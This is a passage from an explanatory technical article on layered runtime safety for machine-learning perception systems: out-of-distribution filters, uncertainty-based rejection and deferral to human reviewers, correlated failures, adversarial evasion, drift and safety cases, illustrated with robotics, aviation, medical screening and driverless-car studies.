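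The system also slightly missed its guarantee on ordinary inputs. True joint positions fell outside their spheres 1.6 times in 10,000, compared with a target of 1. The calibration data came from half of one person's recordings and the test data from a different person, so the two were probably not quite exchangeable. Thousands of consecutive frames of one person also contain much less information than the same number of independent frames.

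Thumm and colleagues therefore didn't derive the robot's failure rate from the 99.99%. They estimated it from test data as the product of three quantities:

**dangerous failures per hour = checks per hour × P(prediction fails) × P(collision | prediction fails)**

The shield checks the robot's plan every 4 milliseconds, or 900,000 times an hour. Each prediction consists of 130 spheres, one for each of 13 joints at 10 moments, and fails if any sphere doesn't contain the joint's true position. In the test data, 436 predictions failed. Because consecutive predictions share most of their poses, Thumm and colleagues treated the test set as much smaller than it was, and calculated an upper limit of 1.3% on the probability of failure.

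They then replayed the failed predictions 265 billion times around a simulated robot, with the person in random positions. The shield failed to prevent a collision in four replays. Allowing for chance, this gives an upper limit of about 8.1 in 100 billion for the last term. The product is 0.95 dangerous failures per million hours, with 99.999% confidence. This is just below the limit of one per million hours that collaborative robots commonly have to meet. Meeting that limit is only one of the requirements for certification.

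The confidence level covers chance variation in the test, not differences between the test and a real factory. The simulated person was in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes an hour. If the person were always in its path and the risk rose in proportion, the bound would be about 26 times higher, or 25 in a million.

The OOD filter contributed almost nothing to this result. It removed 2 of the 436 prediction failures and none of the four collisions. The bound was 9.48 in ten million without the filter and 9.50 with it. If the filter had rejected bad predictions more often than good ones, the bound should have fallen. The conformal spheres mattered far more. When Thumm and colleagues replaced them with uncalibrated ones based on a bell curve, collisions rose from 4 to 24,722. When they instead calibrated one threshold for all 130 spheres together, there were no collisions and the bound fell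 to 0.19 in ten million, although the median volume was 4.6 times larger.

The test recordings show people in the same kind of setting as the training data, so the filter had little to reject. Thumm and colleagues tested the monitors separately. The image monitor distinguished ordinary frames from pictures of tigers with an AUROC of 0.998, and the motion monitor distinguished normal movement from the same poses in shuffled order with an AUROC of 0.986. A worker who is kneeling or half hidden behind a large panel would be a more useful test than tigers, which are far-OOD inputs that a factory camera will never see, because the pose network might still report a plausible but wrong position for the worker.

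## What does the second layer cost, and how should the thresholds be set?

Each check withholds some predictions that would have been right, so adding a second check withholds more of them. When OOD inputs are rare, almost everything a filter rejects is in-distribution. The acceptable number of withheld predictions depends on the system's fallback. In a hospital, the fallback is usually a doctor, who has limited time and also makes mistakes. A developer can work out both thresholds from these consequences, but the best filter threshold also depends on the share of inputs that are OOD (the prevalence), which developers seldom know.

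### Most rejected inputs are ordinary

Take a million inputs, of which 0.1% are OOD, and a filter with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 10%. The filter rejects 900 of the 1,000 OOD inputs. It also rejects 49,950 of the 999,000 ID inputs. That makes 50,850 rejections, and only 1.8% of them are OOD. With prevalence π, false-alarm rate *f* and miss rate *m*:

**share of rejections that are OOD = π(1 − *m*) / (π(1 − *m*) + (1 − π)*f*)**

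A better detector would hardly help at this threshold, since catching all 1,000 OOD inputs would raise the OOD share of rejections to only 2.0%. For half the rejections to be OOD, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09%. A conformal threshold needs more than 1,100 calibration inputs to reach that rate, and lowering the rate lets more OOD inputs through. Benchmarks commonly report miss rates at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which may be too high for a system with rare anomalies to use. If 10% of inputs were OOD, about two-thirds of the same filter's rejections would be OOD.

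The uncertainty layer then adds its own rejections. As with several detectors, the total depends on how much the rejections overlap. If the filter rejects 5% of ID inputs and the uncertainty layer 10%, the pair rejects 10% at best, 14.5% if the two are independent and 15% at worst. In the EEG test, the pair rejected nearly as many ordinary segments as the sum of the two layers' separate rejections. This is to be expected, because developers choose the two layers to react to different inputs. Even more predictions are lost if each one needs a long run of accepted inputs, as with the robot's pose histories.

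### Three monitors on a landing approach

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* reports an experiment from April 2026 that measured these losses in aviation. A small object detector had to draw a box around the runway in images taken during landing. The researchers trained it on synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. They counted an image as wrong if the detector missed the runway, drew an extra box, or placed the box too loosely. An image had to pass three monitors:

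- The first monitor checks the operational design domain. It compares the aircraft's position and attitude with a cone of normal approaches, which for example allows at most 10 degrees of roll.
- The second is an OOD filter. It measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of the four is extreme by the standards of the training images.
- The third looks at the values in the detector's last layer before the output. The researchers drew boxes around the values that correct detections produced in training, and the monitor rejects detections that fall outside them.

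The third monitor takes the place of the uncertainty layer but does not output a calibrated probability, so this is only an approximate test of the pair.

The experiment uses three measures, each a share of all images. Safety gain is the share that the detector gets wrong and the monitor rejects. Residual hazard is the share that the detector gets wrong and the monitor accepts. Availability cost is the share that the detector gets right and the monitor rejects. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures.

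| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 100% | 20.2% |
| Design domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 79.5% | 19.6% |
| OOD filter | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 80.9% | 19.9% |
| Internal features | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 89.4% | 18.1% |
| Filter and features | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 72.7% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 59.2% | 17.7% |

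Together, the three monitors cut the residual hazard from 20.2% to 10.5%. They also wrongly rejected 31.1% of all images, which is 39% of the images the detector got right. The researchers take the near-additive safety gains as evidence that the monitors complement each other.

The last column is less encouraging, because residual hazard falls whenever a monitor rejects images, even at random. Rejecting 41% of images at random would have cut the hazard to 12.0%, so the monitors' choice of images accounts for only 1.5 points of the improvement. The system was still wrong on 17.7% of the images it accepted. The internal-features monitor alone did almost as well on this measure and accepted 89% of the images.

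The loss of availability might be smaller in service than in these tests, for two reasons. First, the first monitor rejects only images from outside the approach cone, where the system isn't supposed to operate, so an engineer might not count those rejections as a loss. Second, the filter rejected 19% of the undamaged test images. With the paper's example cut-off of 1%, applied at both ends of four measurements, it should reject at most 8% of images like the training ones. Twenty-two runways probably contain too little variety to show what a normal image looks like, and some test images also lay outside the cone. More varied training data might therefore recover part of the loss.

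### Damaged images

The researchers then damaged the test images in five ways, each at three strengths. The aircraft's recorded position didn't change, so they tested only the filter and the internal-features monitor. The figures are again shares of all images.

| Damage | Detector wrong | Errors the filter caught | Right predictions the filter rejected | Errors the features monitor caught | Hazard left with both |
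|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, mild | 28.1% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 6.6% | 3.3% |
| Fog, mild | 24.2% | 8.9% | 31.1% | 5.0% | 12.6% |
| Gaussian noise, mild | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian noise, strong | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 27.5% |

The filter accounted for most of the reduction in errors. On eight of the fifteen kinds of damage, it left errors on no more than 1.2% of images, but it rejected about 95% or more of the images to do so. Under mild Gaussian noise, it rejected nearly every image, including the 68% that the detector had right. The researchers consider such losses acceptable because these faults are rare. That is reasonable for an occasional bad image, but a slightly noisy camera would probably make the system unavailable for the whole approach.

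The filter failed in the opposite way on frosted blur. Medium-strength blur nearly doubled the detector's errors, but the filter rejected 19.4% of the images, hardly more than the 19.1% it rejected when they were undamaged. The internal-features monitor also did poorly on damaged images, catching less than 6% of the errors under strong noise.

The researchers run the filter first because it doesn't need the detector's output, so the system can reject an image before running the detector on it. The internal-features monitor does depend on the detector, and whatever disturbs the detector can disturb the monitor too, so they want to use it only on images that have passed the filter. With fixed thresholds, the order affects the computing time and how the developer should calibrate the later layer, but not which images the system accepts. They conclude that availability remains "insufficient for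 deployment in safety-critical systems".

### Passing doubtful cases to a doctor

When the fallback is a human, lower availability means more work for people. In the Dutch breast-screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center tested whether an AI model could handle the exams for which its uncertainty was low. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* describes the 2025 study. The system had an uncertainty layer but no OOD filter.

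The team used 41,469 past exams from Utrecht, setting thresholds on half the patients and testing on the other half. For each exam, the model gave a probability of cancer and an uncertainty, computed as the entropy of its average score for the most suspicious region. When the uncertainty was low, the model either cleared the exam or recalled the woman for further tests. Two radiologists read the rest.

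The model was certain about 38% of exams, so the radiologists' reading workload fell by 38%. The system recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 exams, compared with 23.9 for ordinary double reading, and found 6.6 cancers per 1,000, compared with 6.7. The uncertainty measure separated easy exams from hard ones. The model's AUROC for cancer was 0.96 on the exams it was certain about and 0.87 on the others.

These results are promising but rest on few cancers. In the half of the data used for testing, about 20,700 exams, the difference in detection was about two cancers. Among the exams the model was certain about, it found 85.4% of cancers and the radiologists found 88.9%, a difference of about three cancers. The study was also retrospective, so it can't show how radiologists would behave if they saw only the difficult exams. The savings would be smaller for younger women with dense breasts, because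 the model was more often uncertain about them. RSNA reports that the AI alone would decide to recall "19% of women", but this must mean 19% of the recalled women, since the programme recalls only about 2.4% in total.

### Counting the reviewer's mistakes

Selective risk leaves out the inputs that the system rejects, so a cautious system can look excellent while it passes its errors on to a tired doctor. Konuk, Welch and colleagues, in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, count every mistake, whoever makes it:

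**joint risk = (model's mistakes on accepted inputs + doctor's mistakes on referred inputs) / all inputs**

An invented example with 1,000 scans shows why referring more cases can do harm:

| Model's confidence | Scans | Mistakes if the model decides | Mistakes if a doctor decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Middle | 200 | 30 | 20 |
| High | 700 | 21 | 56 |

The model alone makes 91 mistakes and the doctors alone 96. Referring the low-confidence scans to the doctors reduces the total to 71, and referring the middle group as well reduces it to 61. Referring any of the high-confidence scans adds mistakes, because the model makes fewer mistakes on those than the doctors do.

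This also lets us interpret *e*₁, the cost of rejecting an ID input in the optimal rule, as the chance that the doctor gets the case wrong plus the cost of the doctor's time. The value of 0.2 in the earlier scan example could be the sum of a 0.15 chance of error and 0.05 for time.

Konuk and colleagues measured the effect on ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients. Sixty-six doctors took part, and about 14 assessed each exam, so the study had real human errors to work with for every case. At its best setting, the combination of model and doctors did better than either alone. On images from unfamiliar ultrasound machines, it improved F1 by about 4% over either and needed 75% less of the doctors' time.

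The best share of cases to refer varied a lot. On familiar data, a network with temperature scaling did best when it referred 5% of cases, and one ensemble method did best when it referred 40%. On data from unfamiliar hospitals or machines, the best systems referred more. Konuk and colleagues warn that a threshold chosen on validation data may not suit OOD inputs, so a new site needs its own calibration data.

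The doctor's error rate also changes over time with fatigue and cognitive biases, but most deferral methods treat it as fixed, as Mou and Wynn (2026) point out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*. Their method uses a reviewer's recent right and wrong answers to decide who should take the next case, and it improved results in image classification, medical diagnosis and hate-speech detection. A hospital could use this method only where it learns the correct diagnosis quickly enough to keep the reviewer's record up to date.

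### Deferral on unfamiliar images

*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compares two ways of deciding which cases a doctor should see. In learned deferral, the classifier has an extra output, "defer", and training penalizes it for using that output. The alternative is to use an ordinary classifier and defer cases when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The comparison used about 101,000 retinal photographs, around 3% of which showed glaucoma.

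Learned deferral worked at low deferral rates, but the two versions began to defer the wrong images once they deferred more than about 15% and 40% of them, respectively. One version had learned to defer images of glaucoma whether or not it would have classified them correctly. On images with added noise, it consistently deferred images it would have got right. Most of the uncertainty methods did better on familiar images, where deferring more raised accuracy on the remaining images. Only two of the five still did this on noisy images.

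However, most uncertainty values lay so close to zero that a tiny change in the threshold sometimes made the system defer every image. In a hospital, a change in the fourth decimal place could leave doctors with more images than they can review.

Wundram and Baumgartner also tested their models on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. No model classified these acceptably, so they didn't test deferral on them. The sensible response is to reject all images from such a camera until the model has been adapted to it, and a filter can do that more reliably than a threshold on the failing model's confidence.

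### Input filters in eye clinics

Real rejection rates are available from screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The software first decides whether a photograph of the retina is good enough to grade. This quality filter is narrower than a general OOD filter, but it has the same kinds of drawbacks.

An early example of these costs comes from Google's system in eleven Thai clinics. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) found in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* that the system's image-quality requirements conflicted with conditions in the clinics. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a news report on the study. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist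 at another clinic on another day, and nurses lost time retaking pictures of eyes they believed were healthy.

By 2025, a Google system called ARDA had screened more than 600,000 patients in India. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports on a random sample of 4,537 of them. ARDA classified 20.9% of the images as ungradable for retinopathy, compared with 13.1% for human graders. The ungradable rate was 32.5% for patients over 60 and 14.9% for younger ones, possibly because cataracts and small pupils are more common with age.

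The developers had chosen this trade-off, setting the filter to protect the accuracy of the model behind it. On gradable images, ARDA detected 97.0% of severe cases. It referred every patient with an ungradable eye, so protecting accuracy led to extra visits, mostly for older people.

The safety of such a filter depends on whether patients complete the referral. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, tested a product called IDx-DR on 1,716 patients at a German diabetes clinic, without dilating their pupils. The filter rejected 25.5% of patients, and another 7.8% lacked the necessary images. Ophthalmologists found that 313 patients had disease serious enough to refer. The published rates imply that IDx-DR detected 165 of these, missed 18 and gave no result for 130.

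Its sensitivity was therefore 90.2% on the images it accepted and 52.7% over all patients. The second figure is the share of patients needing care who receive it if none of the 130 patients without a result sees an ophthalmologist. If all 130 do, the share rises to 94%.

A second product, RetCAD, marked only 7% of the same patients as having inadequate images. Rejection rates thus depend heavily on the developer's choice of threshold. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review of deployed systems, found rates from 3% to 24%. A low rate can also mean that the filter is missing unusable images. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, an Indian study, human graders considered 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, but the software accepted more than 99% of all the eyes and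 caught only 8% of the ungradable ones.

### When many requests arrive together

A fallback that can handle the average workload may still fail if many inputs need attention at once. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that the spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

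The driving-safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The confirmation rule dated from early deployment, when the fleet was smaller. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could act with fewer confirmations.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles. If each request took one minute, they could answer 4,200 an hour, or 1.4 per vehicle. That is enough for scattered requests, but not if every car meets several dark traffic signals in an hour. A developer should therefore compare capacity with demand in the worst plausible hour as well as on an average day, and decide in advance what the system does while it waits for an answer.

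### Setting the two thresholds

The optimal rule weighs both risks for each input. A developer who keeps two separate thresholds can use the same costs in five steps:

1. Price each outcome in units of one ordinary mistake. In the scan example, rejecting an ordinary scan costs 0.2, a prediction on an OOD scan costs 10, and rejecting an OOD scan costs nothing.
2. Set the uncertainty threshold from the first price. Franc and colleagues show that when no inputs are OOD, the optimal rule accepts a prediction only if its chance of error is at most the cost of a rejection. Here the system withholds predictions with a calibrated confidence below 80%.
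3. Tighten the filter for as long as the extra OOD inputs it catches save more than the extra false alarms cost. A false alarm costs slightly less than 0.2, because some of the rejected predictions would have been wrong. If 3% would have been, the net cost is 0.17.
4. Add up the expected reviews and compare them with capacity. If there are too many, raise the price of a review and repeat the earlier steps. Raising the cost of a rejection from 0.2 to 0.25, for example, lowers the confidence threshold to 75% and also favours a looser filter.
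5. Repeat the calculation for the lowest and highest plausible prevalence.

The next table applies the third and fifth steps to 100,000 scans. The filter's rates are invented. They include only scans that the uncertainty layer would have accepted, as a share of all ID or OOD scans. Savings are measured against having no filter, in units of one ordinary mistake.

| Filter | Extra ID scans rejected | Extra OOD scans caught | Saving if 0.01% are OOD | Saving if 0.1% are OOD | Saving if 1% are OOD |
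|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.1% | 30% | 13 | 283 | 2,983 |
| Medium | 1% | 60% | −110 | 430 | 5,832 |
| Strict | 5% | 80% | −770 | −49 | 7,158 |

Each tenfold change in prevalence changes the best setting. The medium filter performs better than the loose one above a prevalence of about 0.05%, and the strict filter performs better than the medium one above about 0.34%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the strict filter is worse than no filter.

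Radiologists' capacity may determine which filter to use. Suppose the uncertainty layer already sends them about 10,000 of the 100,000 scans, and they can read 12,000. The strict filter would add at least 5,000 scans, well over the 2,000 they have room for. The medium filter would fit, adding about 1,100 if 0.1% of scans are OOD and 1,600 if 1% are. Compared with the loose filter, the medium filter does worse by the equivalent of 123 ordinary mistakes if only 0.01% of scans are OOD, but better by the equivalent of 2,849 if 1% are. The medium filter is therefore the better choice unless the developer has good evidence that OOD scans are extremely rare.

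The harm from a prediction on an OOD scan matters as much as the prevalence of such scans, because the optimal rule multiplies the two when OOD inputs are rare. If experts can't agree whether such an error is 10 or 100 times as bad as an ordinary one, the best threshold is as uncertain as it would be if estimates of prevalence differed tenfold.

Some developers set targets instead of costs. Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, in *DEGRE*, choose the threshold τ that minimises:

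**w_A × max(0, target accuracy − A(τ)) + w_R × |target rejection rate − R(τ)| + w_E × E(τ)**

Here A is accuracy on accepted images, R is the rejection rate, E is calibration error, and the weights *w* express priorities. Administrators may find such targets easier to state than costs. But the formula penalises rejecting too few images as heavily as rejecting too many, and it omits prevalence.

Setting targets also doesn't guarantee a usable system. Nguyen Hong and colleagues aimed for 99% accuracy and a 5% rejection rate on medical scans. With ensembles of five networks, their rejection score came fairly close on six data sets, rejecting between 3% and 7% of images. The energy score rejected between 93% and 100%. Developers should therefore treat review capacity as a fixed limit and discard any score whose rejections exceed it.

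### Estimating prevalence

The filter's overall rejection rate *R* gives a first estimate of prevalence:

**π = (*R* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)**

With a false-alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 40%, a rejection rate of 1.06% implies a prevalence of 0.1%. But a true false-alarm rate of 1.06% would produce the same number of rejections with no OOD inputs at all. When a threshold is calibrated on 999 inputs, its true false-alarm rate can easily differ from the target by more than 0.06 percentage points, so we can't measure a low prevalence from the rejection rate.

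Auditing a random sample of incoming scans works better, if the auditors can recognise an OOD scan. If they find none in 1,000 scans, prevalence is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. In the example, that is enough to rule out the strict filter but not to choose between the medium and loose ones. To show that prevalence is below 0.05%, they would have to check about 6,000 scans and find none. A developer who can't run such an audit can start from a budget for false alarms, based on how much spare time the reviewers have. Narasimhan and colleagues define the OOD detection problem in terms of such a budget.

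The rejection rate is still worth checking daily. If it jumps from 1% to 5% overnight, calibration error is unlikely to be the cause, and someone should look for a new or broken scanner before the reviewers fall behind.

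## When do both layers fail together, and what must a safety case show?

Both layers fail together when the classifier represents an unfamiliar input much like a familiar one and labels it confidently, when an attacker designs an input to pass both checks, or when conditions change so gradually that nobody notices both thresholds are out of date. An object detector that misses a pedestrian also gives the uncertainty layer no prediction to assess. A safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, therefore needs evidence of how often the two layers fail on the same inputs.

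### How misses overlap

Suppose the filter misses 10% of dangerous inputs and the uncertainty layer misses 20%. If the misses are independent, the pair misses 10% × 20% = 2%. If the uncertainty layer misses everything that the filter misses, the pair misses 10%, no better than the filter alone. Between these extremes, the result depends on the correlation *r* between the two layers' misses. With miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂:

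**share missed by both = *m*₁*m*₂ + *r* √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))**

The square root is 0.12 here, so a correlation of only 0.25 raises the joint miss rate from 2% to 5%.

Safety engineers speak of common-cause failure when one condition defeats several safeguards. With these two layers, the cause is often just that some inputs are harder than others. In this invented example, the layers' misses are independent within each group of inputs:

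| Dangerous inputs | Share | Filter misses | Uncertainty layer misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far-OOD | 90% | 1% | 12% | 0.1% |
| Near-OOD | 10% | 91% | 92% | 83.7% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 20% | 8.5% |

The pair's miss rate is more than four times the 2% predicted by multiplying the two layers' overall miss rates, and nearly all the missed inputs are near-OOD. A developer who knew only those two rates couldn't tell this system from one that misses 2%.

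In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says that applicants who duplicate a function to make it more reliable should check that the supposedly independent items "have uncorrelated errors".

### What the layers share

If both layers rely on the classifier's features, both can fail at once, because no score computed from those features can detect a difference they don't contain. If a scan of an unknown disease produces the same features as a typical scan of pneumonia, the filter accepts it and the classifier predicts pneumonia with high confidence. Any thresholds strict enough to reject that scan would also reject typical scans of pneumonia.

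A developer can reduce the overlap by computing the OOD score from something other than the classifier's features:

| Source of the OOD score | What it still shares with the classifier |
|---|---|
| The classifier's features | Camera, training data and learned features |
| A separate network | Camera, and often training data |
| Brightness, edges and other pixel statistics | Camera |
| Another type of sensor | Weather, mounting and power supply |

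A separate network may detect details that the classifier ignores, but if it was trained on the same hospital's scans, its training data had no examples of the unknown disease either. Pixel statistics don't depend on what any network has learned, but they miss changes that don't affect them, such as the frosted blur in the runway test. A second sensor can supply information the camera didn't record. The robot arm that works beside people has no such backup, because its poses, monitors and predictions all depend on the same two cameras.

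### Pedestrians the detector overlooks

An object detector draws boxes around the things it recognises and gives each box a confidence score. If it misses a pedestrian, there is no box and therefore no score to compare with a threshold. The out-of-distribution filter could still reject the whole image, but it may not if the image shows an ordinary street with one person half hidden behind a van.

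Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested whether OOD scores can predict when a detector will miss a person. They ran the YOLOv8 detector on 2,693 photographs containing 10,777 people, and it found 64.3% of them. They called a photograph unsafe if the detector missed anyone in it. Three OOD scores computed from the detector's features distinguished unsafe photographs from safe ones with AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.54, hardly better than guessing. Evidently, the features are not much more unusual when the detector misses someone in a familiar scene.

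Their own monitor adds a second network, DINO, which learned from unlabelled images. The monitor converts the detector's features into one vector of 64 numbers and DINO's features into another. It is trained to point the two vectors in similar directions when the detector has found everyone and in different directions when the detector has missed someone. The angle between the vectors is the warning score. Two random 64-number vectors are nearly always close to perpendicular, so a meaningless input should trigger a warning by default.

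This monitor reached an AUROC of 0.93. Zimmermann and colleagues set its threshold to reject 5% of safe photographs. In the photographs it then accepted, the detector had found 84.5% of the people, which is far better than 64.3% but still means it missed about 15 in 100.

The monitor achieved this gain by combining the detector's and DINO's features with examples of the detector's failures. With DINO's features alone, an OOD score raised the figure only to 65.2%, and a classifier trained on the failure examples reached 69.1%. None of the comparisons used failure examples with the detector's features alone, so it is unclear how much the second network contributed.

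The monitor helped much less on six sets of unusual images, such as sketches, cartoons and tattoos. The share of people found in accepted images averaged 34.2%, compared with 29.1% without a monitor. The paper's conclusion also gives 85% for "novel visual domains", but its own results contradict this. In images of rain, snow and fog, the set most relevant to driving, the share rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. On sketches, an ordinary OOD score did better than the new monitor (34.1% compared with 29.5%). A developer might therefore use both a failure predictor for familiar scenes and an OOD filter for strange ones.

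Running DINO on every image takes time, so Zimmermann and colleagues suggest checking only some frames of a video. But if the system checks every tenth frame at 30 frames a second, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves 4.6 metres between checks.

### Confident mistakes on familiar inputs

Hodge and colleagues point out that a model can have gaps even where it has enough data. Their example is a traffic sign that appears in the training images but that the model never learned to recognise, because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. A filter that measures distance from the training data probably won't flag this sign, because the training data contains similar images. If the classifier confidently mistakes it for another sign, neither layer rejects the prediction.

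Such failures are easy to overlook because they affect the same kind of input every time. Suppose one patient in 500 has a disease that the classifier always labels, with high confidence, as pneumonia. The mistakes would lower overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, but the system would misdiagnose every patient who has the disease. Testers need to report results separately for different groups of inputs, which requires someone to think of the right groups.

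### Inputs chosen by an attacker

In an evasion attack, someone makes a small change to an input that causes a large change in the model's output. A miss rate measured on a benchmark is a poor guide to this risk, because it describes a fixed collection of OOD inputs, while an attacker can find out which inputs get through and send more like them. The likelihood ratio in the optimal rule assumes a stable OOD distribution, but here the distribution changes as the attacker adapts. Conformal guarantees don't apply either, because the attacker's inputs aren't exchangeable with the calibration data.

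Even a very low miss rate may offer little protection. If the pair misses 0.1% of some type of manipulated image, an attacker who can try 3,000 independent images has a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

EASA's guidance also covers "oracle" attacks, in which someone learns about a model by sending it inputs and observing the outputs. Reporting which layer rejected an input makes these attacks easier. A developer may therefore want to show the reason for a rejection to staff but not to the person who submitted the input.

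A second layer probably helps less against attackers than against accidents. If both scores come from the same network, a change that moves an image's features towards the centre of a wrong class can make the image look more familiar and less ambiguous. A separate network should make an attack harder, but Zimmermann and colleagues warn, without having tested it, that a change designed to fool both of their networks could get past the monitor.

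In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated all ten detectors of adversarial images they examined by tailoring their attacks to each one. In 2024, EASA still found "no commonly recognised protection measures" that worked in all cases, and warned that an AI application's protection may degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology. A developer who tests only with attacks on the classifier will therefore overestimate how well the filter and the uncertainty estimates together resist an attacker who knows about both.

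A certified defence relies on a proof that covers every change up to a stated size. Suppose a filter rejects scores above 10, and an OOD image scores 14. If the developer can prove that changing each pixel by at most two brightness levels moves the score by no more than 3, the altered image will still score at least 11, and the filter will reject it. If the image scores 12, the proof doesn't rule out a drop to 9, which the filter would accept. Because the system rejects an input if either layer does, a proof for one layer is enough to protect against that change. But it doesn't cover OOD images that the filter already accepts, or larger changes, such as a sticker that completely alters a few pixels.

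Attackers may also want the system to reject ordinary inputs. With two layers, they have two ways to cause false alarms, and enough false alarms could overwhelm the reviewers or stop a fleet of vehicles.

### Thresholds that go out of date

Conditions can drift without anyone changing the model. Hodge and colleagues list causes such as a worn sensor mounting that vibrates more, a mix-up between Celsius and Fahrenheit in the software, and more rain or fog than the designers expected.

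Suppose the OOD scores of ordinary inputs follow a bell curve. The threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their average, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. Scores for a certain fault follow a curve of the same width, centred 4 standard deviations above the ordinary average, so the filter misses about 5% of faulty inputs. The next table shows what happens if all the scores move by one standard deviation.

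| Change | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 5% |
| An ageing camera raises all scores | 9% | 0.4% |
| A software update smooths the images and lowers all scores | 0.04% | 25% |

Staff will probably notice the extra false alarms from the ageing camera. The software update is more dangerous, because the filter appears to work better than before while missing five times as many faults. A fall in the rejection rate therefore needs investigating as much as a rise.

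The same update could make the classifier overconfident, so that only 70% of the predictions it makes at 80% confidence are correct. The uncertainty layer might still withhold as many predictions as before, in which case its rejection rate would not reveal the problem. To detect the overconfidence, the developer has to collect correct labels for recent inputs. About 200 labelled cases at 80% confidence would usually reveal a drop of this size.

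Recalibration can introduce new errors. If the developer resets the filter every month using only the inputs it accepted, each new threshold rejects another 1% of them. After twelve resets, the false-alarm rate is about 12%, even if conditions haven't changed. If the developer uses every recent input instead, the filter comes to accept inputs affected by a slowly worsening fault. Having reviewers check a random sample of recent inputs, including rejected ones, before adding them to the calibration data is safer. Keeping the original calibration set also lets the developer measure the total drift in conditions.

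### Keeping the system running on a safe value

Some systems can replace a doubtful estimate with a cautious one and carry on. Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, describe four ways to do this, using the example of one vehicle following another. If the leading vehicle is on a slippery road, it can't stop as sharply, so the follower can safely drive closer. A model estimates the friction μ under the leader's wheels, and the dangerous mistake is an estimate that is too low. If friction limits the leader's braking, the safe gap is:

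**gap = follower's stopping distance − *v*² / (2*g*μ)**

where *v* is the leader's speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose the leader is travelling at 20 metres per second and the follower needs 60 metres to stop. The safe gap is 19 metres if μ is 0.5, but 40 metres in the worst case, which we can take to be a μ of 1.

An "uncertainty supervisor" receives one estimate and the uncertainty about whether it is too low. If the uncertainty exceeds a fixed limit, the supervisor substitutes the worst-case value. A "safety margin selector" receives the uncertainty for every possible value and can choose the lowest value that stays within the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.1%, and the true friction has a 20% chance of being above 0.5 and a 0.1% chance of being above 0.8. The supervisor would replace an estimate of 0.5 with the worst-case value of 1, so the gap would be 40 metres.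 The selector would use 0.8, for a gap of about 35 metres.

The other two patterns are versions of these in which the limit depends on the situation. For example, the system might accept more uncertainty at low speed, where a collision would do less harm. Groß and colleagues conclude that using such information improves performance, but they note a warning in ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for cars, against dividing situations so finely that each one seems to need less protection. If several estimates are uncertain, they have to share the total allowance for error, so the system falls back on worst-case values more often.

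A filter fits well with these patterns because the system can switch to the worst-case value whenever the model's input is unfamiliar. The patterns don't help if the filter accepts the input and the model's uncertainty is far too low. They also require a value that is always safe, as there is for friction. A diagnosis has no such value, since both "healthy" and "pneumonia" can be harmful if wrong, so a medical system usually has to pass the decision to a person or order another test.

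### What the safety case should contain

In the process that Hodge and colleagues describe, developers start from the hazards of the whole system and work out what each learned component must do to control them. Someone must approve the safety case before deployment, and the developer must keep it valid while the system is in use.

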